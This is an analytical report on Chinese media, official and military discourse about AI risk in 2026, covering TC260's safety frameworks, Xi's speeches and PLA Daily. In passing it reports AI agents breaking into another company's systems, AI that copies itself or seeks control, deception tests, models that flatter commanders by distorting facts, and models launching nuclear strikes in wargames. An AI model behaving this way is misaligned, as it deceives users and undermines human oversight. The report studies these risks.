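On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused his industry of gambling with everyone's lives. Four days later Amodei published an essay on the need to "pace the frontier". He argued that AI was increasingly able to help build its successors, and that within 6 to 12 months groups of AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet. He wanted outside evaluators inside AI companies, common standards among companies in democracies and, eventually, agreements between governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis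 Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him.

The first Chinese reports resembled those in Duff's sample. The Sina Finance columnist Wali Cunfu (瓦砾村夫, 2026) summarised the essay within about an hour, without comment, in *Anthropic首席执行官撰文呼吁放缓前沿AI进展，马斯克赞同*. The next morning, the news site Phoenix relayed the New York Times's account, but under a mocking headline that begins "Sprinting while shouting stop!", *一边狂奔一边喊停！AI大佬罕见达成共识* (凤凰网, 2026).

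The Paper published a longer and more balanced article, *三巨头齐踩刹车，AI扩张会减速吗* ("Three giants hit the brakes") (澎湃新闻, 2026). One of its Chinese experts, Tian Feng, warned that AI agents now act in milliseconds while human safety teams need minutes or hours to respond. Another, Hu Yanping of Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, said doomsday talk was partly exaggeration and the selling of anxiety, but that existing safety mechanisms were almost useless in open environments. The article left out Amodei's demands about China.

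Guancha, a nationalist news site, built its story around Amodei's remarks about China, which Chinese outlets had often cut from their coverage of him in January. In the headline of *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (观察者网, 2026), it complained that Americans drag China into the debate whether or not they want to slow AI down. It said Amodei wanted any slowdown to preserve the American lead and favoured tighter controls on chips and on the copying of American models.

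The January essay called the Party a threat to humanity, which is dangerous to repeat in China, while the later one expressed a wish to keep China behind, which editors could present as evidence of American selfishness. By then, Foreign Ministry spokespeople had also commented on the subject, so editors had a safe line to quote, and both Guancha and The Paper quoted a spokesperson. The cuts in January may therefore have had more to do with protecting the Party's image than with avoiding the topic of US-China rivalry altogether.

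Some headlines were more dismissive than the articles beneath them. Huanqiu, the Global Times site, published *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥* (环球网, 2026), "AI 'doomsday theory' refuted by UN experts". One expert in the article says that stoking fear doesn't help, another says that the truth lies between doom and indifference, and a third, Yoshua Bengio, says that experts disagree about what the evidence implies. None of them refutes the doomsday theory. The flat denial comes from Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia and does not speak for the UN. He put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at zero.

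The technology site IT Home relayed a Business Insider article as *多名研究人员称“AI末日论”存在夸大成分* ("Several researchers say 'AI doomsday' claims contain exaggeration") (IT之家, 2026). The full headline adds that AI cannot yet do real harm in the physical world. The researchers made the narrower point that AI can design a virus on a computer, but someone must still build it in a laboratory and test whether it spreads. One of them, a law professor, also warned that autonomous AI could worsen cyberattacks and surveillance.

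State media gave the danger some consideration. On 1 October, after OpenAI disclosed more incidents, People's Daily Online carried Science and Technology Daily's *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗* (2026), an article on whether frequent loss-of-control incidents mean that AI development should slow down. Coverage in September and October varied widely. The 2025 study had suggested that more uniform coverage would be a sign that Beijing had made the race to advanced AI a security priority.

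### Voices and images

These articles repeatedly feature the same few people. Foreign company heads such as Amodei, Altman and Musk give most of the warnings, while Huang denies the danger. Among Turing Award winners, Hinton and Bengio argue for taking the danger seriously, and Sutton and Yann LeCun argue against it. Chinese scientists and scholars appear less often, and none of the articles quotes the head of a Chinese AI company expressing fear of extinction.

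Warnings often come with vehicle metaphors, such as a car at a cliff, a train and especially a brake pedal. Writers who doubt the motives of those giving the warnings prefer metaphors of deceit. In *五个男人的一台“AI末日”戏* ("Five men's 'AI doomsday' drama", 商隐社, 2026), the essayist Haoran called the argument a play and wrote that if debate could prevent the end of the world, it was never the end of the world.

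### Hype, or a brake on latecomers?

One argument Chinese sceptics make is that extinction is unlikely. Huang Tiejun, a professor at Peking University, told a seminar that AI would regard people as people regard apes, and asked whether humans want to exterminate apes.

The other argument is that the warnings serve American companies. Li Yuhua makes it in *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (虎嗅, 2026), an article written for a WeChat account linked to Guancha and republished by the business site Huxiu. The title refers to the Hongmen banquet of 206 BC, where the host's adviser planned to have a guest killed. Li argues that Washington could invite China into a joint slowdown with American tests, American monitoring of computing power and outside inspection. China would struggle to catch up if it joined and look irresponsible if it refused.

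Li also gives each company a motive. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of about $2 trillion, although its revenue in May was running at about $47 billion a year. A longer gap between models would give it more time to earn money from existing ones. OpenAI would be able to pause an expensive building programme, and Musk's company would have time to catch up.

Global Times made a similar case to foreign readers. In *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (Global Times, 2026), Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology institute in Beijing, said the leaders wanted to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers. Liu Dian of Fudan University added that established companies can afford safety tests and audits more easily than newcomers.

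A year earlier, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University had argued more generally in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025) that countries and companies compete to define AI risk. In Dong's view, talk of "existential risk" from the most advanced models makes American companies seem both the source of the danger and essential to controlling it. Dong still wants technical research and practical safeguards, and does not conclude that the danger is imaginary.

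The charge about latecomers has a basis, since Amodei openly asked for export controls and a continued American lead. It is also partly an American argument, as Li and Global Times both cite David Sacks, a former White House adviser who accused the companies of seeking rules that would protect them from competitors. Chinese readers therefore get much of both their scepticism and their fear from the United States.

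### Replies from Chinese writers

She Zongming accepts most of the criticism of Anthropic's motives but still thinks the danger from AI is real. In a column for the technology site DoNews, *AI是《九阴真经》，但Dario Amodei不是王重阳*, he compares superintelligence to the secret manual in a Jin Yong martial arts novel, which gives fighters great power but can also destroy them. In the novel, a master whom everyone respects locks the manual away. She Zongming argues that Amodei lacks that standing because he profits from the technology. As evidence of the danger, She Zongming cites hundreds of OpenAI's agents working together to break into another company's systems, and safety researchers leaving their jobs in alarm.

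She also answers Huang Tiejun's analogy with apes, arguing that humans leave apes alone because the two hardly compete for resources, while AI might need the resources that eight billion people already use. The history of apes weakens Huang's analogy more than She allows, because hunting, farming and logging have endangered every species of great ape, even though few people want to exterminate them.

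Hu Xijin, a former editor of Global Times, changed his emphasis within two weeks. On 13 September, in *美方极力想窒息中国，自己却突然大岔气了* (Hu, 2026), he blamed the danger on a deformed American industry that had built a huge brain without a body. He said China was developing both, because its AI had factories, power grids and hospitals to work in. On 24 September, after Amodei addressed the UN Security Council, Hu still doubted in *“AI可能毁灭人类”喊到安理会上，若真发生会多恐怖？* (Hu, 2026) that AI could kill everyone, because a virus would weaken as it spread and AI has no hands. But he argued that heeding Amodei's warning would lose the world some time and "quick money" if it proved wrong, while people might not live to regret ignoring it if it proved right.

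Li and Zhang would dispute Hu's estimate of the downsides of a slowdown, because it could also leave a country that is behind permanently behind. Their objection is stronger against Amodei's plan, which protects the American lead, than against one that bound every country equally. Global Times had also complained that Anthropic was not slowing its own work. Less than a week later, according to Hu, Amodei told the Security Council that Anthropic would slow its work unilaterally.

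Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, took a different position in October. *美国巨头们呼吁放缓AI开发* (快科技, 2026) reports his view that people in China probably sense the risks less than Americans do because Chinese models are weaker. He therefore thinks Chinese companies should catch up first, and that they would then come to share the Americans' judgement. Xu doesn't call the warnings hype or a trap, but under his plan Chinese developers would discover the most serious dangers only after building systems that could cause them.

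## What political purposes does official talk of AI risk serve?

Chinese officials use warnings that AI might escape human control to blame the United States for reckless military AI, promote rules made through the UN, object to export controls and justify supervising AI at home. They had been giving such warnings for two years by September 2026, when Guancha and The Paper quoted the Foreign Ministry on American calls to slow down. Warnings that serve these purposes can still be sincere, and specialists on Chinese policy disagree about how worried the leaders are.

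### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, published the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024. The framework lists AI risks and countermeasures. The last risk on the list is that AI might copy itself, gather resources on its own, become self-aware and try to "seize control from humans". The framework covers this risk in one sentence, under ethical risks, just after an entry on changing attitudes to employment, fertility and education.

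Two other entries are more obviously political. One is that "certain countries" might use export restrictions to cut off chips, software and tools, which TC260 listed among AI's "inherent" safety risks, alongside bias and invented answers. The other is that AI-generated content might threaten "ideological security", roughly the Party's hold over what people believe. The document therefore uses *anquan* for risks as different as AI rebelling against humans, foreign chip bans and politically unacceptable chatbot answers.

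TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released version 2.0 of the framework on 15 September 2025. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), a China Daily report, quotes the new passage on loss of control. The drafters wrote that nobody can rule out sudden "leaps" in intelligence, after which AI might acquire resources, replicate itself, develop self-awareness and end up "vying with humanity for control". The 2024 version listed nearly the same behaviours but did not mention sudden leaps.

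The countermeasures changed more. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, describes a new appendix that puts human control first among the principles for trustworthy AI. The drafters wanted people to keep the final decision at critical stages and suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. They also warned that terrorists could get weapons knowledge from AI models and that criminals could retrain open models for their own ends.

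Two Chinese experts took the passage on loss of control seriously. On the website of the CAC, the internet regulator, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote that the framework protects national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Hong Yanqing, a law and cybersecurity specialist at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that it had brought existential risks into policy. Official commentators have reason to praise an official document, but these two could have praised its rules on labelling AI content without mentioning survival.

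The framework isn't law. Experts from government institutes, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei contributed to version 2.0 under the CAC's guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests that the annual updates keep the CAC influential while it holds off on new binding rules. If so, part of the motive may be bureaucratic, since publishing the national list of dangers gives an agency a claim to manage them. TC260 issued version 3.0 in September 2026, according to *AI Safety in China* (2026), a newsletter on AI safety from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI.

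### Xi Jinping in 2026

On 30 January 2026 Xi spoke to the Politburo about "future industries" such as quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and robots. Xinhua published a summary the next day. In the translation in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), Xi asks officials only to "guard against related risks".

The Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published the speech in full on 1 June. In *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* ("Forward-looking planning and development of future industries"), Xi names the risks as technology getting out of control (技术失控), ethical lapses and misuse of data. He opens the last of his five points by demanding stronger centralised authority for the Party leadership, then asks for systems to monitor technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies.

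Xinhua's omission looks like ordinary shortening. Its summary also dropped the line about the Party's centralised authority, which no censor would object to. The phrase about technology out of control is only four characters long in a speech mostly about growth, and Xi wasn't speaking specifically about AI. *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (2026) gives his other four points in English, and they cover planning, research, companies and funding.

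Xi became more specific in July. On 8 July he told a meeting of China's leading scientists that the "double-edged sword" effect of technologies such as AI was increasingly evident. On 17 July he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first appearance there in person. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) asked governments to take AI's "inherent and secondary risks" seriously and keep AI under human control. He closed by saying that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve their measures against loss of control (失控). In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this Xi's first known mention of AI-specific loss of control.

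Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, notes how prominently Xi placed the phrase "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), and Arcesati thinks it might show concern about flaws in the design of AI models. But the framework's drafters sort risks in much the same way, separating those inherent in the technology from those that arise or "derive" from its use. The 2024 version lists export restrictions under inherent risks, and an AI that seizes control under the risks of using AI. Xi's speechwriters probably took the pair of terms from this official scheme, so the phrase doesn't show which of the scheme's many risks worried him.

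### How Party media explained the speeches

People's Daily (2026) printed the Shanghai speech, including its warning about loss of control, in its overseas edition the next day. But the articles interpreting Xi's speeches mostly stressed other things.

Many of these official texts put growth first. In *How Future Industries Will Shape the Future of Industrial Development* (2026), Qiushi's editorial board introduced the January speech with a history of industrial revolutions. The board concluded that countries that develop new industries first gain the initiative, while a country that is slow at one step is slow at every step. Li's *Accelerating Forward-Looking Layout and Development of Future Industries* (2026), published in People's Daily, began with Xi's call for new breakthroughs.

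After the Shanghai speech, Xinhua (2026) ran a feature about more than 4,400 exhibits and the rapid progress of humanoid robots. The feature opens with Xi's remark that human wisdom and international consensus should guide AI. The opening leaves out the sentence about loss of control that comes immediately before that remark in the speech. The feature's first section is about AI as an engine of the world economy.

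Other articles treated the danger as a weakness in people. In a commentary published in Qiushi on 15 July, a writer using the pen name Wen Ping asks whether people will stop judging for themselves and submit to algorithms. Wen Ping blames a Western habit of measuring everything by efficiency, and cites Marx for the view that machines should extend human powers. The deeper danger, Wen Ping argues, is that AI will decide who gets information, resources and opportunities while ordinary people can neither understand nor question it. Wen Ping's remedies are laws, ethics reviews, more responsible companies and better public education.

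Wen Ping describes AI gaining power because people hand it over, and doesn't discuss systems that deceive their makers or resist being switched off. Arcesati takes the commentary as a sign that the Party understands human control broadly, as preserving human judgement and power, whereas Western debates on AI safety focus on superintelligence.

In Shanghai, Xi had also asked how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics. People's Daily's overseas edition responded on 24 July with a page by Wang Meihua about students who let AI write their essays. Wang compared this to eating steamed bread that someone else has chewed, which nourishes but builds no muscle. The column does little to explain why Xi would want emergency response systems.

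Beijing Review, a magazine for foreign readers, published an essay in which Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University argued that AI should not become a tool of competition and monopoly for a few countries.

### The Defence Ministry and *The Terminator*

The most dramatic official warning came from the military. On 11 March 2026, Defence Ministry spokesman Jiang Bin took a question about reports that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of American companies' AI. The questioner added that US forces had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran.

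The reports concerned a real dispute over Anthropic's refusal to lift its limits on using its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. *Drawing the Line* (2026), an essay from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, cites a 5 March Reuters report that the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk".

Jiang Bin began his Chinese reply by listing four practices: militarising AI without limits, using it to violate other countries' sovereignty, letting it influence decisions in war too much, and giving algorithms power over life and death. He said these practices erode ethics and responsibility in war, could make technology go out of control, and might even bring about the disaster shown in the American film *The Terminator*. He then said that people must lead military uses of AI and that China opposes the pursuit of absolute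 military hegemony. He ended by offering to work with other countries on AI governance centred on the UN.

Jiang Bin's reply can be analysed using Entman's four functions. The problem he identifies is armies that give AI too much power. He never names the United States as the cause. That accusation appears in the question, and the only American thing in his answer is the film. But the ministry published the question and answer together, so readers could easily draw the conclusion he left unsaid. His moral judgement is that such armies abandon their responsibilities and bully weaker countries. His remedies are human leadership, an end to the pursuit of hegemony, and the UN. He proposes no inspections or limits on particular weapons, and he doesn't mention the AI that the PLA is building into its own forces.

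*The Terminator* suits this frame well because in it an American military computer network turns against humanity and starts a nuclear war. But the film's machines rebel, while Jiang Bin's four practices are all human choices. He linked these practices to the film's scenario with "even" (甚至) and didn't explain how they would lead to it.

The ministry issued its own English translation, and Xinhua reported the remarks in English the same day. The three texts differ in several places.

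| Point | Ministry, Chinese | Ministry, English | Xinhua, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice condemned | Militarising AI without limits | "Unrestricted application of AI by the military" | Same as the ministry's English |
| Worst outcome | *The Terminator*'s disaster becomes reality | The film's dystopia "could one day come true" | Technology out of control; no mention of the film |
| Human control | People must lead military uses of AI | Also, "all relevant weapon systems" must be under human control | Both demands, in the opening sentence |
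| Goal opposed | Absolute military hegemony (霸权) | "Absolute military dominance" | Same as the ministry's English |

The most important difference is that only the English version demands human control of "relevant" weapon systems, without specifying which ones. Diplomats who negotiate over autonomous weapons would notice this demand. The ministry may have added it for them, or its translators may have thought the Chinese wording about people leading military uses of AI already implied it. Either way, the Chinese statement is poor evidence that the ministry has told its own soldiers to keep every weapon under human control.

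The Chinese text is also harsher than the English. It uses "hegemony", a standard accusation against the United States in Chinese politics, where the English has the milder "dominance". The English words "one day" make the catastrophe seem more distant. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) left out the film, perhaps because it would have distracted foreign readers from the policy. Tencent's news site gave Chinese readers the whole reply in a bilingual copy, beneath a link to ask an AI what crises loss of control might cause.

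Jiang Bin had some grounds for his accusation, but "without limits" is an overstatement. A US directive requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force. The Fudan essay objects that this wording is vague, and that contracts permitting "any lawful" use weaken the limits companies set. It also describes American safeguards and declines to blame AI for the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The essay therefore supports a narrower complaint, that American rules have not kept pace with the deployment of AI. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, told a Senate hearing in May that the policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating".

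### Four political uses

The March statement is the clearest example of officials using AI risk to criticize American military power. It also makes restraint look like a Chinese position, although Anthropic, an American company, had gone further by refusing to allow particular uses of its own product.

Xi's speech of 17 July also served to promote China's leadership among developing countries and rules centred on the UN. He said the world must not create a "new historical injustice" in AI, and promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and an AI system for weather warnings in 30 countries. China had just launched the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries signed up to join, according to PTS (2026), Taiwan's public broadcaster.

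For many of these governments, the most pressing danger may be having no access to AI. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina thinks China's offers probably matter more to countries that have no leading AI laboratory of their own. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China sees commercial and strategic motives as well, since free Chinese models could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Both have doubts. Schaefer wants to see more countries join, and Costigan doubts that Beijing's respect for different cultures extends to Taiwan, which is building a language model to reduce its dependence on Chinese ones.

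The third use, opposing technology restrictions, goes back at least to 9 September 2024, when TC260 listed foreign export controls as a risk to AI safety. Xi returned to the subject in Shanghai, calling on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" immediately after asking for AI to stay under human control. A delegate who applauded his warning about dangerous AI would have found it awkward to object to this call.

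Chinese officials don't oppose all restrictions. In the same 2024 framework, TC260 told Chinese companies to obey export control requirements when they supply models abroad. By July 2026 media were reporting that Beijing might restrict foreign access to some Chinese open models. Arcesati can't tell whether the reason is fear of unsafe models or fear of losing valuable technology. The motive for American controls is unclear in the same way.

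The fourth purpose is control at home. On 30 January 2026, Xi discussed loss of control over AI under the same point as the Party's centralised leadership, which he said would prevent ministries and regions from issuing conflicting orders. In a commentary, Wen Ping extends the argument to companies, asking the state to hold platforms and developers responsible before algorithms weaken people's independence. Officials can use that reasoning to make a company test a dangerous model or hide a politically embarrassing answer.

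American officials use AI risk politically too. When the Pentagon called Anthropic a supply-chain risk, it used the language of security against a company that had refused to drop its safety limits. The Pentagon argued that a supplier shouldn't be able to restrict lawful military operations. That is a serious argument, but the label also put pressure on other suppliers. Scott Bessent had brought rivalry with China into a discussion of extinction by criticising Bernie Sanders's choice of guests.

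### How worried are China's leaders?

Lu argues that officials have become more concerned because Chinese models have improved. While those models lagged, officials treated the safety of the most advanced systems as a distant problem and focused on regulating applications. Now that the models are approaching the frontier, leaders talk about safety earlier and at greater length.

This has some support among people close to the government. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned in July 2025 that AI able to improve itself repeatedly could escape control, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that in February 2026 a think tank under the industry ministry added self-awareness, deception and loss of control to its safety tests.

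Lu's explanation doesn't fit the timing perfectly, because TC260 wrote about AI seizing control in September 2024, before DeepSeek's models succeeded in early 2025. It better explains why the idea rose from the end of a technical list to a speech by Xi than why it first appeared. Officials may also accept that the danger exists without treating it as urgent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

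Diplomatic advantage could explain much of the same language. Lu notes that more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state had asked the UN for binding limits on AI. Appearing to share that concern helps Chinese leaders who want influence abroad and foreign customers for Chinese models. Lu leaves open whether the change is "strategic or opportunistic". Xi's fullest warning fits the diplomatic explanation, since he gave it to an international audience along with a list of gifts.

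But some of the warnings had a mainly Chinese audience. TC260 published both versions of the framework in English, yet Sheehan and Singer think it was meant mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. They note that officials launched version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before a UN meeting where China presented a different AI initiative. They also note that the first version quickly led to work on domestic standards. The January speech is further evidence, because Xi gave it to the Politburo, not to a foreign audience. However, Qiushi may have edited the text before publishing it in June, so the wording is weaker evidence than a recording would be.

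A more sceptical interpretation is that "control" mainly means political control. Arcesati points out that the official word *kekong* is broad enough to allow this. Sheehan and Singer write that control over politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules so far. They also describe the fear that AI could escape human "and therefore the party's" control. A Party leader may see no need to separate the fear of losing human control from the fear of losing Party control.

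Regulators have to separate political control from technical safety. One model could obey its developer perfectly but discuss the 1989 Tiananmen massacre with anyone who asks. Another could refuse every sensitive question but secretly copy itself to other computers. A censor would stop the first and might approve the second, while a safety engineer would do the opposite. TC260's warnings about self-copying and its proposed circuit breakers have little use in censorship, so political control can't explain the whole framework.

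### Evidence that could decide the matter

Officials with any of these motives could have written the same speeches, so the speeches alone won't settle the dispute. But the motives should lead to different behaviour at home.

| Evidence | Fear of losing control of AI | Diplomatic advantage | Political control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | Duties for developers of the most capable models | Few duties that slow Chinese companies | Duties concerning content, data and platforms |
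| Tests before release | Deception, self-copying and weapons knowledge | Tests that foreigners can see, with weak enforcement | Forbidden political answers |
| Messages in Chinese | Warnings as specific as those made abroad | Weaker warnings than abroad | Warnings about rumours, ideology and platforms |
| Costly decisions | Delaying a strong but unsafe model | Few or none | Delaying a politically unreliable model |

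So far the rules are most consistent with the aim of political control. Officials revised the Cybersecurity Law in 2025 to mention AI but gave developers no new binding duties, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. A national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Its American translators, at Georgetown University, say it is unclear how far regulators can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely. Lu describes the requirements for the underlying models as modest.

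Testing is changing faster than the law. The industry ministry's think tank now has tests for deception and loss of control, but companies aren't obliged to delay a model that fails them. Experts have also proposed eight new standards for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* says the proposal deals mostly with data leaks and similar failures but includes limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Schaefer expected Xi's speech to lead to more tests before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. If regulators require tests for deception as well as for forbidden content, the case that official concern is genuine will become much stronger.

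Messages to domestic audiences are mixed. Chinese readers could find Xi's remarks on loss of control in Qiushi and People's Daily, but the articles explaining them tended to discuss growth or lazy thinking. In May 2026 a deputy propaganda chief had listed the dangers of AI for the media without mentioning loss of control. Specialists could write more bluntly. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains officials, used an AI "Chernobyl accident" as a metaphor in a 2025 paper and proposed safety thresholds, backup systems and planning for the worst case. Chernobyl is a less comfortable comparison than *The Terminator* because it happened in a state run by a communist party. The student's paper shows that such comparisons can be published, though not what the leadership thinks.

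Decisions to give something up for safety would be the best evidence that official concern about AI risk is sincere, and by September 2026 there were signs that some might be coming. Concordia AI reported that month that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control as a risk, and that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 had come out in stages. A staged release could reflect safety concerns, a shortage of computing power or ordinary marketing. It would be strong evidence only if regulators had ordered the delay, or the company had accepted a real loss, because of dangerous behaviour in tests.

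China's planned AI law may provide a clearer answer. *中國人工智能立法* ("China's AI legislation"), an essay published in a Hong Kong journal in June 2026, warns against letting "risk anxiety" drive the law and against treating all AI systems alike. Lawmakers could accept that advice and still impose strict duties on the few companies that build the most capable models. If they regulate content in detail but give those companies only voluntary guidance, it will be hard to argue that fear of losing control of AI has had much influence on Chinese law.

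## What does the Chinese military's newspaper say can go wrong with AI?

Writers in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, mostly warn that AI could give commanders bad advice, and only rarely that it could turn on humanity. They describe software that aims at the wrong targets, can't explain its recommendations or tailors them to please the officer who asked. The Defence Ministry's spokesman invoked *The Terminator* in March 2026 to criticise American practices, but PLA Daily's writers are usually discussing systems that their own military wants to use.

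### Counting the articles

Jaehwan Lim, who studies Chinese politics at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, measured how often these subjects come up. For *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched the full text of more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and used keywords to narrow them to about 57,000 on AI, command or Party control. Most of the 57,000 are probably not about AI. Even if the newspaper had published AI articles at its 2025 rate for all eight and a half years, it would have published only about 21,000.

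Lim then looked for combinations of words. An article counted as affirming the commander's authority if it used a phrase that gives a person the final decision or responsibility for it, such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop". Nobody sorted the articles by hand, so the counts measure how often certain wording appears, not what each writer argued. The AI category is broad because it includes any article that mentions unmanned systems, such as a report on a drone exercise.

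| PLA Daily articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth | Share of AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times | |
| Give a human commander the final decision or responsibility | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times | 4.7% in 2018, 6.1% in 2025 |
| Link AI to training data or data quality | 9 | 77 | 8.6 times | 0.9% in 2018, 3.1% in 2025 |

Lim stresses that assertions of the commander's authority rose 3.4-fold, but most of that rise comes from the growth of AI coverage as a whole. If the assertions had only kept pace with that coverage, there would have been about 117 of them in 2025 instead of 153. The increase is even smaller relative to articles linking AI to command, which roughly tripled. Lim's claim that enthusiasm for AI has not crowded out the message is better supported. PLA Daily repeated the message about three times a week in 2025, while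 publishing nearly seven AI articles a day.

Concern about data grew much faster. The exact multiple means little because the count started at only nine articles, but the trend continued, with 71 more articles in the first half of 2026.

Writers usually defend human command on practical grounds, saying that only a person can bear the risks and responsibilities of war. They use operational language more than 20 times as often as the language of Party control. Lim warns against reading too much into this ratio, because the Party controls the army and an argument about professional duty can also serve a political purpose. Officers who write that commanders are irreplaceable are also defending their own jobs.

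### How the failures happen

Some of the PLA Daily articles that Lim found warn that a model trained on skewed data may direct fire at secondary targets. Suppose that most of its training images show supply trucks and only a few show command posts. The model will spot trucks reliably but miss command posts, so the software that allocates missiles will assign them to trucks. Other articles describe a "high score, low ability" trap, in which a model does well in tests that resemble its narrow training data but badly elsewhere.

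Officers may not notice such errors because many models are opaque. A commander sees the recommendation but not the steps that produced it, and so can't easily tell a clever plan from a faulty one.

False information can come from the enemy or from the model itself. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of Chinese military writing for the American research organisation RAND, cites some writers who expect an enemy to use fake signals, maps and videos to deceive Chinese AI. A PLA Daily article of March 2025 told readers to guard against "AI hallucinations", the confident but false statements that language models sometimes produce. Military media also worry about AI fakes that threaten the army's image more than its decisions. In June 2026 an official PLA media account exposed invented army stories and vulgar synthetic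 videos of service members, according to Global Times' *PLA media exposes AI-generated military disinformation with online accounts penalized* (2026).

Over-reliance can do damage even when the information is accurate. Chinese military writers use the term "information cocoon" for a situation in which software shows an officer only what fits the patterns it has learned. The officer stops looking elsewhere and may miss important intelligence or a better plan. Wang and colleagues also report a concern that AI makes mistakes people don't think to check for, because no human would make them.

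In June 2026 a PLA Daily article described a related danger, AI sycophancy, in which a model distorts facts to suit its user. Liu reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* that the article attributed this to training methods and human feedback. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate answers they agree with more highly, so the chatbots learn to agree. For example, if a commander who is sure the enemy will land in the north asks such a model for an assessment, it might emphasise reports from the north, play down those from the south and present the commander's guess as analysis. The article called sycophancy a "severe threat" to command, intelligence assessment and wargaming, and said it made miscalculation, losses and collateral damage more likely.

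Sycophancy is a particular problem for the newspaper's usual remedy, which is to leave the final decision to the commander. That remedy works best when the commander notices the model's mistakes. A sycophantic model's mistakes come from what the commander already believes, so the commander is the person least likely to notice them.

### Human judgement and war with AGI

On 31 December 2024, PLA Daily set out the usual remedy in full, which is to have machines analyse data and suggest actions while people make the final decisions. According to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*, PLA Daily argued that AI works within limits set by its algorithms, whereas a commander can improvise and exploit an enemy's weaknesses. It also said that AI can't reflect on what it has done or take responsibility for it, and that leaving final decisions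 to people guards against errors from AI's "black-box nature".

The article summed up its preferred arrangement as "humans plan and AI executes". This could leave a great deal to AI, depending on what "executes" covers. A commander might, for example, approve a plan to destroy an enemy's air defences and leave software to choose each target. A final human decision is also a weak safeguard when the AI is a black box, because an officer who can't see the reasons for a recommendation can only trust it, reject it or redo the analysis.

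Three weeks later the newspaper gave a full page to a much larger fear. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng (2025) asked how artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches human intelligence, would affect war. Both work at the National Defense University, which trains China's most senior commanders. Hu, who held the rank of major general, was chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system.

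Rong and Hu dispute the view of some scholars that AGI could make war rarer by reducing the misjudgments between adversaries that start wars. They argue that AGI is itself unpredictable and opaque, and that nobody has practical experience with it. Better predictions might also make leaders overconfident and willing to gamble. If AGI gives the attacker an advantage, striking first becomes the best defence, and two countries that would both prefer peace have reason to fear each other. They also expect countries that are behind in the technology to deploy immature weapons.

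PLA Daily sees a dilemma in using AGI as a deterrent. If commanders don't let the AGI fire weapons, it will frighten an enemy much less, but if they do, a machine will decide who lives and dies. As a warning, the newspaper cites wargame research, which it attributes to Cornell University, in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks even from a neutral posture.

Rong and Hu then ask whether people could control AGI at all. They cite Geoffrey Hinton's remark that he has never seen a less intelligent thing control a more intelligent one, and leave the question open. American safety researchers fear the same loss of control. Rong and Hu want people to keep control of AI and align it with human values, but they don't conclude that China should stay away from AGI. They say the first tasks are learning to cooperate with AGI and guarding against an enemy's surprise attack with it.

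The article shows that senior military academics know this argument and that the newspaper's editors will print it, but not that many officers share the fear. The English translator writes in closing comments that the article had no visible follow-up and that Chinese military writing over the next year turned to practical matters such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek's models.

### The connection nobody makes

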